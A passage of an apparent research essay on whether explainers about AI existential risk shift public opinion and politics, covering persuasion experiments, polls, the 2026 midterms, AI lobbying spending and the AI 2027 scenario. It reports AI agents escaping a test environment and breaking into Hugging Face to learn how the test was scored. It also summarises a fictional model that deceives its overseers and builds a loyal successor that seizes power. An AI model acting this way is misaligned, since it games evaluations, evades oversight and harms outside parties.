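*Memes > Doom* (Hall, 2026) found about three times as many TikTok and YouTube videos by "adopters", who embraced AI, as by "resisters". The study checked whether social media is as full of warnings about the end of humanity as successful explainers can make it seem. It collected about 25,000 videos from 2026 that matched keywords for positive or negative views of AI and together had more than 2 billion views. Language models sorted the transcripts by attitude and then by topic, using thresholds set with hand-checked samples.

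Existential risk made up 8 per cent of the resisters' content, weighted by views. Theft of creative work was the largest topic at 22 per cent, followed by deepfakes and misinformation at 19 per cent. Job losses and general hatred of AI each made up 13 per cent, and energy use and data centres made up 6 per cent.

The 8 per cent figure covers only some of the videos about AI in the collection. If the three-to-one ratio holds for views as well as for numbers of videos, existential risk accounts for about 2 per cent of views across the whole collection. That estimate also depends on what counts as adopting AI. Memes and visual effects made up 43 per cent of the adopters' content, and one reader objected that making a funny clip with AI does not express an opinion about it. Excluding those clips raises the share to about 3 per cent. Another reader pointed out that views are not endorsements,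 since platforms show AI clips to people who dislike them.

The share is small on any of these counts, but 2 per cent of 2 billion views is still 40 million. Hall's figures also cover only two platforms, and Coxon's post alone had more than twice that many views. Many of the most popular videos on existential risk were clips of well-known figures such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, so a scientist's interview can become an explainer without any campaigner writing a script.

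### Experiments on persuasion

In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander, who later helped write AI 2027, tested whether essays about AI risk could persuade his readers. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes how he assigned more than 3,000 people to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether the universe is a simulation. He removed the authors' names from the essays. Seventy per cent of participants said they finished the one they were assigned.

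The main question was how concerned people were about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10, and concern rose by an average of half a point. Readers of the four AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than the placebo group, but no essay was clearly better than the others. Answers to more specific questions moved by similar amounts. For instance, the average rating for how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8. After a month, about two-thirds of the increase in concern remained.

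Assigning people by birth date is close to random, so the essays are the most likely cause of the difference. Still, a commenter suggested that readers might have been polite to a writer they liked, and most could tell whether their essay was meant to convince them. The sample was also unusual, since 60 per cent already knew the subject fairly well and only about 2 per cent had never heard of it. The one-month result is based on the 2,347 people who came back, out of 3,627 who took the first survey.

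Much larger experiments followed in 2024. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies of 10,800 people in total, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Two studies were in the United States and one was split between the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to see no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not tone.

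People who saw the headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where the increase was 0.31 but was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. A few headlines seem to have a small effect. Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up, and five headlines in a paid survey are a poor proxy for a book or a half-hour film.

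The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on AI risk, tested complete articles and videos in ten surveys of 50 people each, all American or Dutch (Otto, 2023, *Paper Summary*). Participants answered the same questions before and after reading or watching one item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos had more effect than articles. Participants also listed the most likely causes of extinction, and on average 40 per cent moved AI up their list or added it afterwards.

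These surveys had no control group. Some participants might have thought more about AI the second time just because the first questions had mentioned it, and some might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The observatory also counted how many people raised their estimate of the chance of extinction. A reader objected that this count treats people who lowered their estimate as unaffected, so random changes of mind could look like persuasion. The rise in the average estimate, to 20.3 per cent, avoids this problem because the average also reflects estimates that fell.

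*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied a live audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

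The attendees' average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The change depended on how much people already knew:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
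| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers and experts seem to have responded differently, but the fall among experts comes from two people, and Kestin and Soares say the evidence for it is weak. They think experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments, although experts may also just have firmer opinions. In Alexander's experiment, people with only a little familiarity gained 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for everyone, and he did not treat the difference as meaningful.

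The Harvard survey also had no control group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker after listening to him for an hour. He was also one of the two people who analysed the results, which measured his own persuasiveness. The attendees had chosen to come, and their average estimate before the talk was about 50 per cent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average answer to a similar question was 16.2 per cent and the median was 5 per cent.

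The four pieces of research suggest that explainers probably increase concern modestly, at least for a while. Alexander's experiment and those by Hoes and Gilardi provide the strongest evidence because they had comparison groups. None of the four specifically recruited officials, and an official who has heard from lobbyists on both sides may respond more like the Harvard experts than the newcomers.

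Multiplying an experiment's effect by the number of people an explainer reached can overstate how many it persuaded, because survey participants are paid to read the article, whereas many newspaper buyers skip it. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory did roughly this calculation in a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's post. He reported that an average of 22 per cent of people in the group's surveys had lastingly changed their minds, and estimated from newspaper circulation and similar figures that its media work had convinced about 1.8 million people. He conceded that the estimate of views might be too high, but even an accurate figure could include people who skipped the articles. The same problem applies to the AI 2027 video, because the average viewer left before a third of it was over.

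### The charge of distraction

Some critics think successful explainers about extinction do harm by drawing attention away from damage that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a position that *Big bang, low bar* challenges. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords considered the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, although it did not rule out a catastrophe.

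Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects.
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - It allows technology executives to dominate discussions of policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
   - It leads AI companies to steer public debate towards future risks.
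   - It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues dispute the premises. They think the release of ChatGPT explains both the fear of AI and the investment in generative AI, which rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives also dominated debates over tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks. Against the claim that companies steer the debate towards the future, they note that Google's chief executive publicly called biased and inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Politicians have also kept acting on present harms. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and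 President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias and fraud.

They also doubt that attention is always a fixed quantity, since rules for today's systems may help control later ones. But they accept that some trade-offs are possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias might prioritize cleaning up training data, which could do little to prevent loss of control.

These replies weaken the argument but don't refute it. They show that present harms still received attention, but the argument is that those harms would have received more if people had talked less about extinction. For example, a legislature that passed five bills on deepfakes might otherwise have passed eight. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

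Hoes and Gilardi tested a fifth possible effect, whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. Mostly, it did not. In the first study, headlines about existential risk slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms. In the second, the same kind of headlines lowered ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten. This result fits the critics' view best, but it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third study, with 4,800 participants, found an increase of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from chance. In every group of that study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

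The dispute is only partly about whether the public becomes less worried. A survey participant can give both kinds of risk nine out of ten, because rating one highly doesn't require rating the other lower. The critics are mostly concerned with limited resources, such as space on a newspaper's front page, a foundation's budget and the days a legislative committee has to hear witnesses. The three experiments did not measure these.

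The evidence on scarce resources is indirect. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis by Erich Grunewald, which found that public interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations working on it had held steady or grown while existential risk became more prominent. In Hall's collection, deepfakes and job losses each took up more of the resisters' content than extinction did. A better test for legislators would be to count official documents on each type of risk before and after a major campaign, and compare the change with that in places the campaign did not reach. The study of 684 US federal documents described earlier includes a measure of how thoroughly officials cover each risk.

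### Whether to talk about jobs and children instead

Some people who share the fear of extinction also want advocates to talk about it less, but for tactical reasons. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about work, relationships and mental health would mobilise more people. The group includes staff of the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

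They give three psychological reasons. According to terror management theory, people reminded of death cling to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like AI 2027 feels unrealistic. And they engage more readily with things they can connect to their own lives, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues add that searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after conversations with chatbots.

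The persuasion experiments fit the first of these reasons poorly. Headlines, articles and a talk about human extinction all moved average beliefs towards the message, which a defensive audience should have resisted. But Trippenbach and colleagues are mainly interested in whether people will act, and people can come to think a disaster is more likely without doing anything about it.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence comes from two surveys. For the first, in June 2025, the Seismic Foundation questioned about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. These levels of concern give no reason to prefer the proposed messages to warnings about losing control of AI, because Trippenbach and colleagues also report that around 60 per cent of people in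 various polls, including Seismic's, are concerned about loss of control.

The second survey is more useful because it made people choose between messages. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages drawn at random from a set of 18, and participants picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

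So the survey supports the case for jobs and children, but not for mental health, which also did badly. Much of that poor result came from one message, in which a user says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without it, people picked the remaining mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. The support for relationships comes from the first survey and the messages about children, because the second survey did not include relationships between adults as a separate theme.

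In focus groups, people cared about losing their jobs but seldom saw it as a political matter, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain. So a message, even one about jobs, can do best in a comparison of sentences without leading anyone to contact a politician.

The Siliconversations video suggests the opposite, since its title described a trick that "could stop AI from killing you" and it produced at least 2,000 emails. But its viewers had chosen to watch it, and nobody randomly assigned a similar audience to watch a video about jobs that made the same request. Still, the emails show that a message about death can lead some people to act when it gives them an easy task. A fair test would show one group an explainer about extinction and a comparable group one about jobs, end both with the same request, and count how many people in each group carried it out.

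That test would not show what the new campaigners would ask for. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that mobilising people over everyday concerns will create demand for laws that also reduce the more extreme risks. A law that makes chatbots safer for children might reduce those risks somewhat if it let a regulator inspect models before release. But a worker who contacts her representative about losing her job to AI may be satisfied with money for retraining, which would not help keep a more capable system under control.

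## From public worry to political pressure

Explainers seem to make people somewhat more worried about AI, but politicians respond mainly to worries that could lose them votes. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote, or to officials when they set priorities. It can be low even when almost everyone agrees on the issue. A voter who wants the government to test AI models may still choose a candidate because of the price of food, and the candidate then has little reason to care what the voter thinks about testing.

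### Agreement and importance in the polls

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation". The average was above the midpoint in every country and highest in China, Britain and the United States. People on the left and right gave similar answers.

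People can agree with a statement like that without giving anything up, so Lundgren and Tallberg also made them choose. They showed participants pairs of imaginary proposals that put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. Americans also preferred government authority to self-regulation, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. These choices are better evidence than simple agreement, but participants chose only between AI policies and didn't have to rank AI against other issues, such as the cost of living.

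When polls ask voters to name the most important issue, AI comes out much lower. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that 3 per cent of voters in an October 2026 NBC News poll named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. SSRS asked voters a similar question for the AP Voter Poll around the November midterm elections. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that, in early results from about 80,000 voters, about four in ten named the economy as the top issue and three in ten the state of democracy. Only about one in ten named immigration or healthcare.

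AI looks far more important when pollsters ask voters whether it affected their decision than when they ask for the single most important issue. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56 per cent of voters in exit polls called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Voters can give that answer about many issues at once.

| When and whom | Question | Result |
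|---|---|---|
| December 2025, adults in seven countries | Does AI require regulation? | Average above the midpoint in every country |
| October 2026, US voters | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% said AI data centres |
| November 2026, US voters | How much did AI and data centres matter to your vote? | 56% said "crucial" or "a major factor" |

The 3 per cent figure probably understates the issue's importance. Reason points out that voters dislike data centres mostly because they fear higher electricity prices, and someone with that fear might well answer "the cost of living". The 56 per cent figure probably overstates the issue's importance, because the pollster raised the subject with people who might not have thought of it themselves.

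Sponsors can also affect poll figures. Climate Power, a campaign group, published a Hart Research poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). In the AP Voter Poll, voters were split on which party would handle AI better. Both results could be accurate, since the first concerns data centres in battleground areas and the second concerns AI nationally. But a campaign group chooses the questions and whom to ask, and can withhold disappointing results. Climate Power also has a reason to want candidates to think that opposing data centres wins votes.

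Small changes in the wording of poll questions also matter. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. That question is a tougher test of support than simply asking whether people want the rules, because it mentions a drawback. But the word "keep" implies that the rules already exist, so some people may only be defending what they think is the status quo. The figure might be lower if the question mentioned falling behind China.

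### When opinion changes policy

Political scientists disagree about how much public worry influences governments. In a 2003 review, the sociologist Paul Burstein concluded that public opinion usually affects policy, and does so more when the issue is important to the public. He also warned against generalising too far, since researchers tend to study issues the public already cares about.

In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a bleaker conclusion after comparing Americans' answers to 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies, asked between 1981 and 2002, with what the government later did. Once they accounted for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted, average citizens' views had almost no effect of their own. Even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time.

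Their critics think the method hides the influence of ordinary people. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) reanalysed the same data and found that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. That much agreement makes it hard to tell statistically which group the government listened to. When the two groups disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time.

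AI regulation looks like another issue on which the two groups mostly agree. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs also preferred safety to innovation, although less strongly than others. If Burstein is right, campaigners have more to gain from making people who already think AI needs rules care more about the issue than from persuading more people to agree. Gilens and Page's results suggest that campaigners also need organised groups with money, some of which supported them in 2026.

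### What officials already think

Pressure from voters may be unnecessary if officials already agree with them. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

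This is a rare case in which researchers asked officials the same questions before and after a major event. But Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that ChatGPT caused the change. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, for example, also appeared between the two surveys, in March 2023. The letter was partly a response to the new systems, so ChatGPT may have influenced officials both directly and through the campaigners it alarmed.

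The officials' main worries were surveillance, which 83 per cent across both surveys expected to increase, and misinformation, which 69 per cent expected to increase. Most AI risk campaigners talk about other risks. The most popular policy was stricter data privacy, at 80 per cent, although 72 per cent also supported rules to make sure AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Only 30 per cent felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52 per cent did not. Either route may easily influence an official who wants to act but doesn't know how, because she needs someone to tell her what a good rule would look like.

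Members of Congress, who write federal law, may think differently from local officials. Some were already alarmed in April 2026, months before the year's best-known incidents. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee's discussion with executives and academics. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits. Several members worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model the company had restricted because of its hacking ability. Others raised faked pornography and energy use, and a Missouri Republican asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

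### A breach and a resignation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

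That month, six House members from both parties proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, the Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors. It is doubtful that the breach prompted the bill, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, which left about two weeks at most to write a bill in response. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said in late July that he had already been working on AI legislation "for quite a while". Several lawmakers sent OpenAI letters in the following weeks asking about the incidents, and these are easier to connect to the breach.

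Then, in September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both his employer and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. The Korea Times describes the political reaction as broader than the reaction to earlier warnings from employees of the two companies, with Democrats in the lead and a smaller number of Republicans joining them:

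- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked the Speaker of the House to call a special session on AI.
- Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator who may run for president, said Washington needed to "wake up".
- Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs a Senate committee with oversight of the Commerce Department, said that he was working on a bill with Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.
- Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic one, each sent OpenAI questions about its agents.

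Most of the items on this list were statements, which politicians can make within a day. The one bill was probably the legislation Thune had mentioned in July, in which case Coxon cannot have caused it, although he may have made Cruz more willing to discuss it on television.

In the same week, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, California enacted a law on AI auditors, and there were reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to coordinate their activity. The midterms were also eight weeks away. A senator who spoke up that week could have been responding to any or all of these.

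A pollster would need to have asked the same question in June, August and late September to find out whether the breach or the resignation changed public opinion. The November exit polls recorded voters' views only once, so they can't show when those views formed. Even with a well-timed series of polls, it would be hard to separate the effect of Coxon's warning from that of OpenAI's announcement a few days later.

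Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. His view carries some weight because he could have given more credit to campaigns like that of 80,000 Hours, which makes videos about AI risk. But the resignation was itself partly a campaign, because Coxon wrote his warning for the public. The breach had probably helped create the political climate in which that warning spread much further than Jan Leike's similar post of 2024. This resembles the pattern Kingdon described, in which people repeat a message for years until events make others want to hear it.

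### Whether AI mattered in the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. Wiblin says AI was "maybe the fourth or fifth most significant driver of the voter backlash".

The best support for this comes from an AP Voter Poll question about which issues were "crucial" to people's votes. Government corruption and the cost of living were each crucial to about half of voters. Smaller shares said the same of immigration enforcement, the war in Iran and AI data centres. AI data centres could therefore have ranked fourth or fifth, but the Associated Press's report names only these five issues, so either rank would put them last or next to last on that list.

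Voters had many other reasons to reject the Republicans. CBS News (2026) concluded that economic issues had hurt the party. About four in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll said they wanted to express opposition to President Trump.

An issue can also be important to voters without changing how they vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities opposed a new data centre nearby, and most of these opponents voted for Democrats. But most Republicans were also opposed, and they mainly voted Republican. AI helped cause the backlash only if it changed some people's choice of party or made them more likely to vote.

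Some Democrats who won had campaigned hard on data centres. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had made opposition to data centres part of their platforms. In Ohio's Senate race, CBS News found that opponents of data centres voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown. But it was a very good year for Democrats, and these candidates might have won anyway.

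However, Reason cites an analysis posted on social media which found that Democrats who featured data centres in their campaign advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats with little to distinguish them. Another possibility is that candidates in difficult races were more willing to try the issue. Before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly.

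Local ballot measures give clearer evidence because voters could judge data centres separately from the parties. Reason counted 41, mostly proposals for bans, pauses or stricter zoning, and opponents of data centres won all but two. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, so the results may not represent the country. The restrictions also varied, from outright bans to requirements for approval.

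All of these results are about data centres, and people may vote against one for reasons other than the dangers of AI. Earlier polling by CBS found that people worried about the effects on the environment and local resources. Still, the voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were also the ones opposed to local data centres. By election day, two-thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But they could have meant lost jobs or faked videos as easily as loss of control over AI.

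Wiblin's ranking is therefore plausible if "AI" includes data centres and their electricity bills, though the polls cannot confirm it. The polls give much less support to the idea that voters were acting on the warnings in AI 2027 or Coxon's post.

### Money on both sides

Two networks of political committees spent heavily to support or oppose candidates based on their positions on AI. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose funders include Anthropic, wants stricter rules. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, such committees mainly disagree about whether a single national law should override the states' own AI laws.

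NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races not yet called. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's win rate was higher, at 85 per cent against 59 per cent, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it.

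White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races and combined the AI and cryptocurrency industries' committees. The side they backed lost nine of the 12 races called by 4 November. Counting only competitive races is a fairer test, but most of the money came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose main committee, Fairshake, spent $166 million. The combined result is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it seems.

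Individual races are more revealing. The best known was New York's June primary, in which Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, ran for the House.

| Race | Spending by Leading the Future and allies | Spending by groups seeking stricter rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York House primary | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | None reported | Graham lost |
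| Montana House | Over $500,000 for Aaron Flint | Over $1 million against Flint | Flint lost |
| North Carolina House primary | None reported | Over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| Florida House | Over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz, in the primary | None reported | Moskowitz won |

Bores lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Neither result suggests that the committees' spending alone could win a seat. A win also doesn't show that voters shared a committee's view of AI, since they may not know who paid for the advertisements.

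Both sides claimed success anyway. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Both men had an obvious interest in making these claims.

Leading the Future may have wanted to do more than win seats. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, argued that it wanted to frighten lawmakers out of supporting AI regulation at all. If she is right, its greatest success would be to keep lawmakers from introducing a bill, and researchers could not detect that influence from election results. Dür gives a similar example, in which officials anticipate the farm lobby's reaction.

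The public mood seems to have influenced the committees too. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that AI committees were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Miller and colleagues found that Leading the Future and Public First had both largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections. In September, according to the New York Times, Brockman dropped a plan to donate another $25 million. A group has less to offer a candidate if it expects its support to embarrass her, so voters can weaken a lobby without knowing much about the policy.

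### What the new Congress can do with the pressure

Some Democrats took the result as a mandate to act. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, said the new majority must protect jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas for technology executives.

Passing a law is harder. Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 or more seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, which he considers achievable because AI divides the parties less than most issues. But the president opposes binding regulation and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, or about 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives if every Democrat voted to override.

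Wiblin expects Congress to begin with measures already popular in both parties, such as tighter controls on chip exports to China and stronger protection against the theft of AI models. Legislators could also add AI provisions to defence or budget bills, which a president is reluctant to veto, or call company staff to testify under oath. He guesses that stronger laws would require another shock at least as great as those of July and September. He urges people to draft legislation now so that it is ready if that shock comes.

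## Scenario forecasts and the officials who read them

Officials sometimes read warnings about AI before voters raise the subject. In May 2025, about seven weeks after AI 2027 came out, Vice-President J. D. Vance said that he had read it. AI 2027 presented its scenario as one of many possible futures.

### How the authors wrote AI 2027

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. In a shorter scenario he wrote in 2021, he correctly anticipated training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports, but he got many other things wrong. His four co-authors included Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's material to make it engaging.

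According to the introduction to *AI 2027*, the team at the AI Futures Project wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which each player pursues the goals of an actor such as a company or a government. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on technical research.

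AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores to forecast 2025 and 2026. From 2027, its forecast also depends on an estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research, expressed as a "progress multiplier". With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. AI 2027 attributes only about half of all AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, which grows at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 would therefore make overall progress about 5.5 times as fast (half of 10 plus half of 1).

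To set a date for each milestone, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would take to reach it from the previous one, then shortened that time to account for AI's help. For example, if a step would take people five years without AI, and AI made them ten times faster on average, the step would take six months.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
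| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the mental work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

*AI 2027* says that events in 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than in its scenario. At a fifth of the speed, the nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence would become almost four years.

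The story is about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its models to help build the next. China steals one of the models for its own leading company, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, but its training has rewarded it for seeming honest in areas where nobody can check. Researchers find signs that it is working against them, and someone leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

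In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. Officials come to trust the successor, which takes over much of the economy and then kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States combines its leading AI projects, brings in outside researchers and switches to models whose reasoning people can read. The combined project builds a superintelligence that obeys a small group of company leaders and officials, which gives them power over everyone else.

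*AI 2027* says that it aims for predictive accuracy and that neither of its endings is a recommendation. Its writers also denied trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and AI Futures Project staff wrote that they hoped the story would not come true. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, said the scenario could be read either as a forecast or as speculative fiction meant to win readers over to its writers' beliefs, and recommended reading it both ways. Kokotajlo later told a reader of the AI Futures Project blog that the team's top priority was getting the ideas right, followed by explaining them engagingly to a wide audience. Reaching powerful groups was "maybe third priority".

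### Two forecasts in other forms

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about 165 pages long. He mostly argues instead of telling a story. He estimated that larger computers and better algorithms were each roughly tripling AI's effective computing power every year, for a combined factor of about ten a year, or 10,000 in four years. Extending this trend, he concluded that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He expected the US government to take charge of developing such AI by 2027 or 2028, and urged American laboratories to guard their secrets from China and stay ahead. An official could find his advice much more easily than any in AI 2027.

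Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as AI 2027. They expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity did, over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. Adoption is slow because organisations have to rearrange their work, and because people are rightly careful where mistakes could kill someone. They want governments to make society more resilient to a range of possible outcomes. Their forecast has no dated story, which makes it harder to remember and to prove wrong.

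Part of the disagreement is about bottlenecks. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander distinguishes bottlenecks that slow AI research, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow the use of AI in the economy, such as regulation and the time needed to build factories. He argues that smarter researchers would get around the shortage by using computers more efficiently, and that slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not stop them, because an AI company can start using its own models immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a company could get very far alone, since it can learn many things only by trying them in the outside world.

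In November 2025 members of both groups published an article on where they agreed. They supported transparency and auditing, and wanted governments to watch for any company secretly using AI to make very rapid progress. So an official who couldn't tell which forecast was right could still find advice that both sides endorsed.

### What Vance said

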